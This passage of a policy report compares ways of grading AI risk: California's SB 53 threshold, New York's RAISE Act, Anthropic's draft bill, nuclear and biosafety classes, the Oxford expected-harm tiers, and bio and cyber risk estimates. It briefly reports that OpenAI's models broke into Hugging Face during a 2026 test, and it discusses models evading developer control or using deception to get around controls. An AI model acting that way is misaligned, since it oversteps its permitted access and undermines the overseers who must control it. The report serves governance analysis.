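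Yet if the capability grade of a model's weights set a minimum for everything built on them, a phrasebook app built on a powerful open model would get the top grade. Two separate grades would work better. The developer would grade the weights by capability, to decide how to protect them from theft and whether to publish them. Each operator would grade its own application by setting and scale of use, to decide what testing and supervision it needs. The developer has to grade first, because it can no longer withdraw an open model by the time anyone knows the settings in which people use it.

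## United States: a legal harm threshold and a proposed hazard scale

American lawmakers have so far set only one threshold for AI risk, while the Chinese draft standard has five levels. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines one category of catastrophic risk and makes the largest AI developers explain how they manage it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

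The database AGORA, which collects AI laws, reproduces the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage to property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

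- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving the model and other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

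### How the wording narrows the worst case

Without its qualifiers, this definition would cover nearly every capable model, as in the maximum-severity argument. Each qualifier excludes some uses, but none includes a number.

"Foreseeable" excludes harms that nobody could reasonably have predicted, much as the FAA excludes effects that are not credible. "Material risk" presumably excludes harms too improbable to matter, but the law sets no minimum probability. The text would therefore support a developer's lawyer who called a 1-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths immaterial because it is so unlikely, or a regulator who called it material because the expected toll is 100 deaths.

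"Materially contribute" excludes the poisoner's translated catalogue, because the translation does so little towards the poisoning. Material contribution differs slightly from uplift, since a model can contribute a great deal to an attack even if the attacker could have found the same help elsewhere. The exclusion for public information covers such cases, but only if the alternative source is something "other than a foundation model", the law's term for a general-purpose model. This stops earlier models from raising the baseline, as Anthropic's 2023 policy also did.

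The exclusion may have a loophole, because a chatbot's answer posted on a website could count as information from a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion does not apply to a model that assembles facts from forty public papers into a working protocol, unless somebody has already published something close to that protocol. It also covers only information, so it does not apply when a model carries out an attack itself.

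Whether harm meets the threshold depends partly on what counts as a "single incident". If criminals used a model for 1,000 separate frauds of $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. A computer worm that damaged 1,000 companies in a night would probably count as one incident. Somebody has to decide where an incident begins and ends, as in the example of the 1,000 poisoned towns.

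The list of routes also leaves a gap for cyberattacks, which count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack on a hospital chain by an unsupervised agent would fall under the second route, but the same attack would fall outside it if a skilled criminal directed the model step by step, because the criminal would be providing oversight. This would be true however many patients died. A federal bill from July 2026, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), copies California's figures and most of its wording but adds cyber to the list of weapons in the first route, which would seem to close the gap.

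Legislators did some of this narrowing late. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments added the exclusion for public information, removed falls in share value from the damage total, and folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of catastrophic risk. But an earlier Assembly analysis describes a version with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the final casualty figure is lower and includes serious injuries.

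### One severe class, and duties that depend on size

SB 53 has one harm threshold and no scale of severity. A model that could contribute to 60 deaths and one that could contribute to 60 million are both above the threshold, and the law defines no category for harms below it. In the notation used earlier, the only question is whether the list of remaining uses contains at least one u with s(u) above the threshold.

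Reaching the harm threshold also does not trigger any duties by itself. A developer's duties depend on computation and revenue, while the definition determines what the developer must write about. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, which is ten times the EU's figure. Anyone who trains or starts to train one is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is classed as large if its revenue, combined with that of affiliated companies, was above $500 million in the previous year.

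A smaller frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new model, covering details such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments for each release, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

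A company's revenue has little to do with how hazardous its models are, since a company with $400 million in sales can train a model as dangerous as a larger rival's. Legislators chose the revenue condition to spare small companies, but acknowledged in the act's preamble that these companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and of the two groups of developers, but it does not have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk".

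Developers define any graded scale themselves. A large developer's framework must describe the thresholds, possibly in several tiers, that it uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". The developer then describes its safeguards for each result. Because the capability assessment comes before safeguards, it works like an inherent class. However, the legal definition covers the risk from what the developer actually does with the model, which its safeguards can reduce.

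The frameworks that predate California's law don't match its harm threshold very well. An attack that killed 300 people would be far above the law's threshold but far below OpenAI's, which starts in the thousands. A developer can set its own thresholds low enough to cover such attacks, and probably should, but the law doesn't specify how low.

The act also sets no default rule for inconclusive tests. A developer may write a rule that moves the model up a level, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4, or one that leaves it where it was. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act sets no standard for the justification, so a single sentence saying that the new version tracks the threat better might be enough.

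### Fines, and the comparison with New York

A large developer risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The amount depends on how serious the violation is, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Large developers each earn more than $500 million a year, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

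The fine for breaking one's own framework gives developers a reason to write vague ones. It is much harder to catch a company breaking a promise of "appropriate" measures than a promise of a specific safeguard at a specific level. OpenAI's defence in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute rested partly on its framework's ambiguous wording. Outsiders may not learn of a breach at all. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would rest on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The act does protect whistleblowers, which makes tips more likely, but it only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, not to hire any.

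New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours against California's usual 15 days, and assigned oversight to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

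| Text | Casualties | Damage | What the threshold does |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, earlier version | More than 100 deaths | $1 billion | Defines what developers must explain |
| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | The same |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion | Bans release if the risk is unreasonable |
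| RAISE Act, as amended | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Defines what developers must explain |
| Anthropic's draft bill, 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion | Lets a federal judge block release |

The two states now differ little on what counts as catastrophic. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* groups their laws with Illinois's SB 315 as "harmonized approaches". New York legislators removed the only provision under which the harm threshold would have determined whether a model could be sold.

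### The first year in California

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a review of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026, defends the law's lack of fixed standards. It argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in the wrong measures, while late ones may leave people exposed. SB 53 therefore leaves companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, which legislators can use to decide what later laws should require. On this view, the single threshold is meant as a starting point, and legislators can add more severity levels once they know how to define them.

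That is a good argument for a first law, if the evidence arrives. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think that California still has to strengthen the system for evaluating models and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. They say the state's choices in implementing the law include how detailed a framework should be and which companies the law should cover. Some of the group now have a stake in these choices, as one has since joined Anthropic and another works for the Office of Emergency Services.

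The worry about incidents is well founded, because late amendments made several kinds of incident reportable only if they cause harm. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, for example, count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the models had used deception to get around the company's own controls, in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. Each of those conditions could be disputed. A regulator might nevertheless have learned from this event where to set the lower severity classes.

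The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first summary of incidents in 2027 at the earliest, with the companies' names removed. Until then, outsiders have no official count of the reports it has received.

### Anthropic's proposal to make the threshold block releases

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic was showing to lawmakers. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would let the government stop the release of a model that might cause at least $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

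Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would periodically examine a company and its frontier models. An evaluator who found such a danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department would then have to take the evidence to a federal court in Washington, where a judge would decide whether to suspend the model's development, release or internal use. No other part of the government could order a suspension.

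Any threshold can be mocked for what falls just below it, as when TechSpot joked that $999 million of damage and 49 deaths would apparently be fine. But nobody can predict harm precisely enough for the last million dollars to matter. It matters far more whether the assessor credits safeguards before asking what a model "could" cause. If the assessor ignores safeguards, several models already on sale might be over the threshold, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI itself put in its top class. If safeguards count, the assessor has to decide how well a company's filters and monitoring work, which even developers and specialist testers find hard.

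The default would be to allow release, the reverse of the FDA's rule for new types of device. The government would have to persuade a judge that a model was too dangerous, using an evaluator's findings about harm that had not yet happened. An inconclusive assessment would presumably leave the model on the market. This default and the bar on intervention by other agencies both suit companies that sell models.

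The proposal would still be stricter than anything now in force. It would also ease the conflict of interest that Holden Karnofsky described at Anthropic, because outsiders would make the assessment and a court would impose the consequence. The company could pay the evaluators as long as this didn't affect their independence, which may be hard to check.

A spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the ideas in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June. The company wrote that it was more confident about some parts of the framework than others. One difficulty is that California's definition was written to set out what reports should cover, where some vagueness does little harm. If the same definition determined whether a product worth billions could go on sale, lawyers would dispute the meaning of "material" and "single incident".

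### A federal hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), an unsigned policy outline hosted by the news outlet The Washington Sun, proposes replacing the single legal harm threshold with a hazard scale written by the government. It criticizes the fact that a handful of AI developers write their own safeguards, while nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories with set safeguards for each.

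The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would together set AI hazard levels and the safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners with full access to models and facilities would work inside the leading AI companies and check whether the safeguards matched the level.

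Embedded examiners could reduce the kind of imbalance that the FAA faced with Boeing. They would need the expertise to use their access, though, and many people with that expertise work for the companies.

The outline does not specify how many levels the scale would have or what would place a model in each one. It points to two existing systems that classify different things: the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels set by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

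### How nuclear hazard categories work

The Department of Energy categorises its nuclear facilities mainly by how much radioactive material they hold. Its 1992 standard, DOE-STD-1027-92, lists threshold quantities for each radioactive isotope. The thresholds for plutonium-239, which is used in weapons, are as follows.

| Category | What an uncontrolled release could do | Plutonium-239 in the facility |
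|---|---|---|
| 1 | Significant consequences beyond the site | No set quantity; large reactors and facilities that the department designates |
| 2 | Significant consequences across the site | 900 grams or more |
| 3 | Significant consequences only nearby | From 8.4 to 900 grams |
| Below 3 | Less than that | Under 8.4 grams |

The department got these quantities by working backwards from a radiation dose. In simplified form,

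threshold quantity = dose limit ÷ (share released × dose per gram released).

The Category 2 limit is a dose of 1 rem to a person 100 metres away, about what an American receives from natural sources in three years. The standard assumes that a thousandth of the plutonium becomes airborne, so a building holding 900 grams would put 0.9 grams into the air, roughly enough to deliver that dose.

Suppose a laboratory keeps 600 grams of plutonium in its north wing and 450 grams in its south wing. The total of 1,050 grams puts it in Category 2. Good air filters and a sprinkler system don't change the category, which assumes that nothing stops a release. The operator may argue that its plutonium is in a form that disperses less easily, because that is a property of the material, but it gets no credit for containment equipment. The category is therefore almost entirely an inherent class. It determines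 how much safety analysis the operator must do, and the filters and sprinklers count in that analysis.

Different materials add up. If the north wing stood alone with its 600 grams of plutonium and also held 15 grams of tritium, whose Category 2 threshold is 30 grams, the operator would add the fractions:

600/900 + 15/30 ≈ 1.17.

The sum is above 1, so the wing is in Category 2, although neither material alone would have put it there. Taking the highest class, as Toh and Jain do for AI systems, would not have put the wing in Category 2.

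The operator can lower the category by dividing the facility into segments. If it can show that no single fire, earthquake or other event could release material from both wings, it may categorise each wing separately. Without the tritium, the wings hold 600 and 450 grams of plutonium, so both drop to Category 3. The total amount of plutonium is unchanged, but the worst single accident is smaller. If a fire could spread along a connecting corridor, the argument fails and segmentation would underclassify the facility. The European Commission's rule against splitting hiring software into harmless-looking modules guards against similar underclassification.

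Even these thresholds can change. In 2011 the department's nuclear weapons agency adopted updated dose calculations, which raised the lower limit for plutonium-239 from 8.4 to 38.6 grams. A laboratory building at Los Alamos could then hold more than four times as much and stay below Category 3. This looks a little like Anthropic rewording its novel-weapons threshold shortly before having to apply it, but any physicist can repeat the dose calculation and check the new figure.

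### How biosafety levels work

Biosafety levels describe the precautions in a laboratory. They run from 1, for microbes that don't normally make healthy people ill, to 4, for agents such as Ebola virus, which staff handle in sealed suits or sealed cabinets. A separate system sorts the microbes into four risk groups by how badly they harm people and whether treatment exists.

The numbers on the two scales often differ because the right precautions also depend on the procedure. HIV is in Risk Group 3. A hospital laboratory can test patients' blood for it at Level 2, but staff who grow the virus in large volumes or concentrate it need Level 3, because a spill or splash would expose them to far more of it.

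The CDC and the National Institutes of Health publish a manual that recommends biosafety levels for particular agents and procedures, but each institution assesses its own work, usually with a biosafety committee, and decides which level applies. The manual is advisory, although other laws and funding conditions make much of it binding in practice. When little is known about an agent, the manual recommends being conservative, which favors a higher level.

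An AI scale of this kind would assign each model a risk group based on what it can do, and a protection level to each way of using it. OpenAI's access tiers for Astra would fit this scheme well, with ordinary chat and exploit writing treated like different procedures on the same pathogen. The comparison is weaker when it comes to evidence. Microbiologists built their lists from long experience, including records of infections among laboratory staff, and most pathogens change slowly. AI developers release new models every few months, and the agencies would have only a few incidents to test the levels against.

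It also gives less support to the outline's central idea than its author suggests. If institutions decide which biosafety level their own work requires, copying the system would leave much of the decision with AI companies, and independence would have to come from the embedded examiners.

### What would stand in for the quantity of material

Nuclear categories are attractive because inspectors can weigh plutonium. Every gram of plutonium-239 is equally dangerous, quantities can be added together, and a published calculation converts grams into a dose. An AI scale based on quantity would need a measurable property of models that behaves at least roughly this way.

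Training computation is the obvious candidate for measuring hazard because developers can count it before a model exists. But nobody has a formula that converts operations into casualties, and the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Hazards also can't simply be added across models. Two models that are each halfway to being able to help a novice make a weapon won't necessarily help a novice who has both.

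Measured capability is a better indicator of danger, but like the dose per gram of a material, it measures potency without accounting for quantity.

For AI agents, the number of copies running at once comes closer to a quantity. A thousand copies of a hacking agent can search more software than one copy can. If each copy has some small chance per day of doing serious damage, then

expected incidents per day = copies × chance per copy.

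If each of 10,000 copies had a 1 in a million chance of causing an incident on any given day (an invented figure), there would be one incident every 100 days on average. Halving the number of copies would halve the rate. A company can count and cap its agents, and it can limit what each one can access. But all the copies share the same weights, so an instruction that misleads one may mislead thousands at around the same time. In the nuclear standard's terms, they are not independent segments, even if they run in different buildings.

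The number of copies matters much less for weapons knowledge, because one good answer to one capable person may be enough. An inspector also can't use it to detect or measure theft. Stealing 100 grams of plutonium gives the thief only that amount and leaves the facility 100 grams short, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place and can run as many copies as the available computers allow.

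One nuclear rule does carry over to AI. An operator can lower a facility's category by removing plutonium from the building, but not by installing a better filter. Keeping dangerous virology papers out of a model's training data is an attempt to remove the material, while a classifier that blocks questions about virology is like the filter. Under this rule, only excluding the papers could lower the model's level, and only if examiners found that the model lacked the ability, even after someone had tried to train it back in. The classifier would still count towards whether the developer had met the requirements for the model's level.

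The agencies would probably need different measures for different hazards, something like a risk group and a procedure for weapons knowledge and something like an inventory for agents that attack computers or escape control. But the outline calls for one common scale, and the agencies would have six months to agree on it. They would have to decide, for example, whether a single model that can coach a novice through making a pathogen ranks above or below 10,000 mediocre agents with access to a power grid.

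## The Oxford risk tiers: class by expected harm

It is hard to rank systems by capability when they do different things, as with a model that coaches a novice through making a pathogen and a group of 10,000 mediocre agents with access to a power grid. An assessor could still compare the two by estimating how many people each would kill in an average year. That estimate is an expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability.

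In June 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, proposed classing AI systems by expected harm. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) drew on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. They suggest tiers with names such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", each with safeguards fixed in advance. The boundaries would depend on how much risk a society will accept, which they think governments and the public should decide. The EU's Code of Practice, published a month later, based its tiers on capability instead.

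Each boundary would be an "X% chance of Y harm". In one example, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while 95% and 5% chances of the same harms might both be unacceptable. A single limit on expected harm gives all four results only if the serious harm is between 17 and 95 times as bad as the insignificant one. Real harms differ by much more than that, so a regulator may have to set a separate limit for each size of harm. Caputo and colleagues use both expected harm and a grid of likelihood against severity, without settling which should prevail.

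### Classifying again and again

Developers would classify a system repeatedly, starting before it exists.

| Stage | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | A forecast from the planned computation, data and design | A preliminary tier; protection against theft starts at once |
| During the main training run | Tests of partly trained versions | Extra precautions if the model is ahead of the forecast |
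| After the main run | Tests of the finished base model, combined with what is known about likely attackers | A fuller risk estimate and a choice of safeguards |
| After training in how to behave | New tests, with the safeguards in place | More safeguards, or a decision about release |
| After release | New attackers, new jailbreaks, or tools that make the model more capable | A higher tier and new safeguards if the risk has grown |

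A released model could therefore move up a tier even if its weights had not changed. The developer would need help to notice some causes of such a move. Caputo and colleagues think that governments are better placed than AI companies to find out what terrorist groups can do, and that they could share this information with developers.

Assessors would use numbers wherever they could. Cybersecurity looks like the most promising field for this because companies already report many attacks. AI will also probably break into weak systems before hardened ones, which would give some warning. Where the margin of error is unacceptably large, assessors would use representative scenarios instead. A scenario that had fully come true would indicate the top tier, and partial signs of it would indicate lower tiers. If scenarios did not work either, assessors would assign tiers by capability.

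The proposal does not specify how large a margin of error is unacceptable. A developer who disliked the tier that its estimate led to could call the estimate too uncertain and switch to a method that gave a lower estimate. A rule that switching methods may never lower the tier would prevent this.

### Why one terrible use no longer decides the class

Expected harm avoids the maximum-severity problem by replacing the maximum with a weighted sum. In the earlier notation,

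H(m) = Σ [p(u | m) − p(u | no m)] × s(u), over all uses u.

Suppose a phrasebook app adds one in a billion to the yearly probability of an attack that would kill 10,000 people. The attack stays on the list of uses, but the app adds only 0.00001 expected deaths a year, so it stays in the bottom tier. The assessor doesn't need to set a minimum probability to exclude the attack, as they would under the filtered form of worst-case classification.

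The total also doesn't depend on how finely the assessor divides the uses. Small added risks to 1,000 towns add up to the same total whether the assessor records them as one entry or as 1,000 separate entries. Many small frauds also count in full, although none of them would meet California's threshold for a single incident.

The rising baseline remains a problem, because the assessor still has to choose what to compare each model with.

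### Five expected deaths a year

Take a model that raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 0.10% to 0.15%. All the numbers in this example are invented. The model adds

(0.0015 − 0.0010) × 10,000 = 5 expected deaths a year.

If the tier boundaries are at 1 and 10 expected deaths, the model's estimate of 5 puts it in the middle tier. But if that estimate is off by a factor of ten, the true figure would be either 0.5, which is in the bottom tier, or 50, which is in the top tier.

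Much smaller errors also matter, because the result is the difference between two small probabilities. Suppose each probability could be wrong by a fifth. The chance without the model would be between 0.08% and 0.12%, and the chance with it between 0.12% and 0.18%. The difference could be anywhere from zero to 0.10 percentage points, or from 0 to 10 deaths. Nobody can estimate the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack to within a fifth. However, an expert who overestimates one probability will often overestimate the other, so the errors partly cancel.

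### What a safety buffer does to the example

Caputo and colleagues expected this problem and proposed safety buffers, margins that keep borderline systems from being placed in a lower tier. The buffer would grow with the possible measurement error and be larger in the higher tiers, where a developer would need stronger evidence to shrink it.

They give no formula, but a simple one is to multiply the estimate by the largest error factor that the assessor can't rule out. With a tenfold error, the model's 5 expected deaths become 50, and the model returns to the top tier. To keep it in the middle tier, the developer would have to show that the estimate was too low by at most a factor of two.

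Like Anthropic's default rule for Claude Opus 4, the buffer can move a model to the top tier because of uncertainty alone, but its effect is milder because only models with estimates fairly close to a boundary move up. The phrasebook app would stay in the bottom tier even with a thousandfold buffer. Developers can bring a model back down by paying for better evidence. They could also do so by understating the error in their estimates, and Caputo and colleagues warn that competition may tempt companies to cut corners.

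The effect of safeguards is measured in the same unit. A filter that removed nine-tenths of the added risk would cut the estimate from 5 deaths to 0.5. The tenfold buffer would raise that to 5, so the model would drop to the middle tier. Under a "risk budget", a developer could choose the cheapest set of safeguards that brought the risk down to an acceptable level. A regulator could instead require particular safeguards whatever they cost, which Caputo and colleagues think may be better while the science is immature. They add that an extremely capable system may belong in the unacceptable tier despite its safeguards if attackers can remove them.

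They would eventually like to weigh a system's benefits too, since withholding a useful model also does harm. For now they would leave out benefits because they are even harder to measure than risks.

### Estimates of biological risk

Real estimates have wider margins of error than the tenfold one in the example. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk that one person or a very small group would deliberately cause an epidemic. Its model has six factors, from the number of people of various backgrounds to the deaths in an epidemic.

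If future AI systems passed certain capability thresholds and developers added no safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. The top of that range is about 250 times the bottom, so if each tier covers a tenfold increase in harm, as the middle tier does in the example, the range would span at least three tiers.

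Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the analysis and gave similar central estimates, with an even wider range. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but they were responding to Righetti's reasoning, which may have kept their estimates close to the original ones.

Multiplication accounts for much of the width. Suppose each of six factors could be wrong by three times in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and at the same level of confidence the product could be wrong by about

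3^√6 ≈ 15 times

in either direction, a spread of more than 200-fold. If all six errors point the same way, the product is wrong by 3⁶, or 729 times. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that most current risk models treat their factors as independent, and argue that this is rarely justified. An AI system that helps with one step of an attack probably helps with others.

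Assumptions about severity can also move a result by a whole tier. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems gained several specified abilities. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the increase adds 1,200 expected deaths a year, a tenth of the 12,000 that Righetti found. The survey's increase in probability was slightly larger than Righetti's, but Righetti's central figure for a single epidemic was 2.5 million deaths.

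### When a trial tests the forecasts

One important input to estimates like these is how much AI helps novices do laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested this by giving 153 novices eight weeks to attempt a set of laboratory tasks. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models from the summer of 2025. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

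The median forecast was that 27% of the group with AI would complete the three main tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%. The trial shows that experts can be wrong by a factor of five or more about a number that goes into a risk estimate, but it can't show how much the far stronger models of late 2026 would help a novice.

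The same people estimated the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. After they saw the results and each other's forecasts, the median fell to 0.2% and the range narrowed. The narrower range is encouraging, though people can also converge on a wrong answer.

A fivefold error in the input changed the estimated risk by only a third. The small change may be correct, since laboratory skill is just one of several barriers to an attack, but it also means that most of the estimate came from judgments the trial did not test.

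### Estimates of cyber risk

Cyberattacks are far more common than biological attacks, so assessors have more data. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack with a six-step method from a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). For each kind, they multiplied

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success,

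first without AI and then with AI at a given score on hacking benchmarks. A computer drew thousands of values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the total.

Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Recruiting experts for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so language models simulating experts supplied the rest. AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Both humans and language models estimated the increase in total risk for the ransomware scenario, and the human estimate could be more than ten times as large as the models'. The uncertainty also grew as the assumed AI became more capable, which is when a regulator would most want a reliable number. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

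In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to turn such calculations into common thresholds for all AI companies. They estimated that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year in cyber damage if anyone could use it through a public API. The estimate starts from a baseline of $500 billion in yearly cyber damage without AI, for which the plausible range is $100 billion to $1 trillion. Most of the other inputs are the researchers' own illustrative assumptions.

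Some conclusions hold despite that much uncertainty. Even with the lowest baseline, public access would add expected harm well above the benchmark of $1 billion a year, and a tenfold error matters less when the estimate is far from a boundary. But the result for vetted customers depends on the assumptions, because safeguards would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows, and nobody has measured whether they do.

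About 73% of the added damage came from phishing and other ordinary crime. The calculation also left out AI that helps defenders, who are probably strongest against those attacks. The large headline figure is therefore weaker evidence of harm from catastrophic attacks than it seems.

Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold for biological risk. Even in cybersecurity, their lowest proposed threshold does not depend on the dollar estimate. A model crosses it if, in tests with a fixed computing budget, it sometimes completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Although they started from expected harm, this threshold is a capability test, which is the last resort in the Oxford order.

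### Harms that resist numbers

Caputo and colleagues concede that some harms, such as damage to fundamental rights or to the information people rely on, seem inherently qualitative. Loss of control over an AI system is also hard to quantify because its possible outcomes vary so much.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran into this difficulty in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, when they asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks on a five-level severity scale. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. They acknowledge that these may not be equivalent, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If each tier covered a tenfold increase in harm, a hundredfold mismatch would move a harm by two tiers.

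With no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

The risks overlap a good deal, so the answers imply a figure lower than 85%, but few people who gave them would probably accept anything close to that. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. The margins can also mislead, because they describe the panel's average opinion, which could be precise and still wrong. The panel gave the highest-rated risk, AI with dangerous capabilities, a 21.5% chance of catastrophe, with an interval of only 16.9% to 26.4%.

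The Oxford approach uses scenarios for these harms, and Raman and colleagues also recommend qualitative assessment alongside numbers. This avoids inventing an exchange rate between votes and lives. But it gives up the common unit that made expected harm attractive, so a regulator would have to assign a separate class to each kind of harm or go back to using the highest class.

### What an average hides

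Expected harm can put two very different systems in the same tier. Suppose one system causes five accidents every year that each kill one person. Another has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of causing an attack that kills 10,000 people, and otherwise kills nobody. Both cause 5 expected deaths a year, but many people would want stricter rules for the second, since a society can learn from small accidents and correct their causes.

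Murray and colleagues recognise that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. A regulator could set a limit on that as well, for example

P(more than 1,000 deaths in a year) ≤ 1 in 10,000.

The system that risks a mass-casualty attack would break this limit, but the one that causes separate accidents would not. *Dark Speculation* (2025) makes a related case for combining scenarios with an estimated distribution of losses, which would keep extreme outcomes visible.

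Extreme outcomes can also dominate an average. Suppose an analyst adds to the second system a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a billion deaths. This adds 1,000 expected deaths, 200 times the original total. A one-in-a-billion chance would add only 1. Analysts can't distinguish between those two probabilities with the available evidence, yet the choice between them decides the tier. An analyst could put almost any capable model in the top tier this way, which amounts to the maximum-severity argument with a guessed probability added.

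Leaving such outcomes out can make the estimate too low. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, point out that an estimate covering only some scenarios is a lower bound, while a regulator setting safety thresholds may need an upper one. Nobody can check the estimates against past AI catastrophes the way insurers check flood models against flood records.

The suggested remedy is to aim for the right order of magnitude and to compare several models built on different assumptions. Two models may give very different estimates of total damage but both show that one safeguard would prevent more of it than another. Expected harm is therefore useful for choosing between safeguards even when it can't be used to assign a tier reliably.

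## Banks' internal ratings and the incentive to report a lower class

An estimate of expected harm can be wrong by a factor of ten without anyone cheating, so outsiders can't easily tell an honest error from a self-serving one. Most AI developers make these estimates themselves and also pay for the safeguards the estimates require. Nobody seems to have measured how much this conflict of interest affects the classes assigned to AI models, but economists have measured its effect at banks, some of which have rated the riskiness of their own loans for regulators since 2007.

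A bank's rating is the probability that a borrower will default, not a measure of severity. But it serves the same purpose as a severity class because it determines how much protection the bank must have.

### Why a lower rating saved a bank money

Equity, which regulators call capital, is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Shareholders usually want the bank to hold less of it. If a €100 loan earns €1 after all costs, the return is 12.5% on €8 of equity but 25% on €4. Deposit insurance and the hope of a bailout strengthen this incentive, because others bear part of the loss if the bank fails.

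Basel I, the international agreement of 1988, sorted loans into a few broad groups, each with a risk weight from 0% to 100%. The rule was

required equity = 8% × risk weight × size of the loan.

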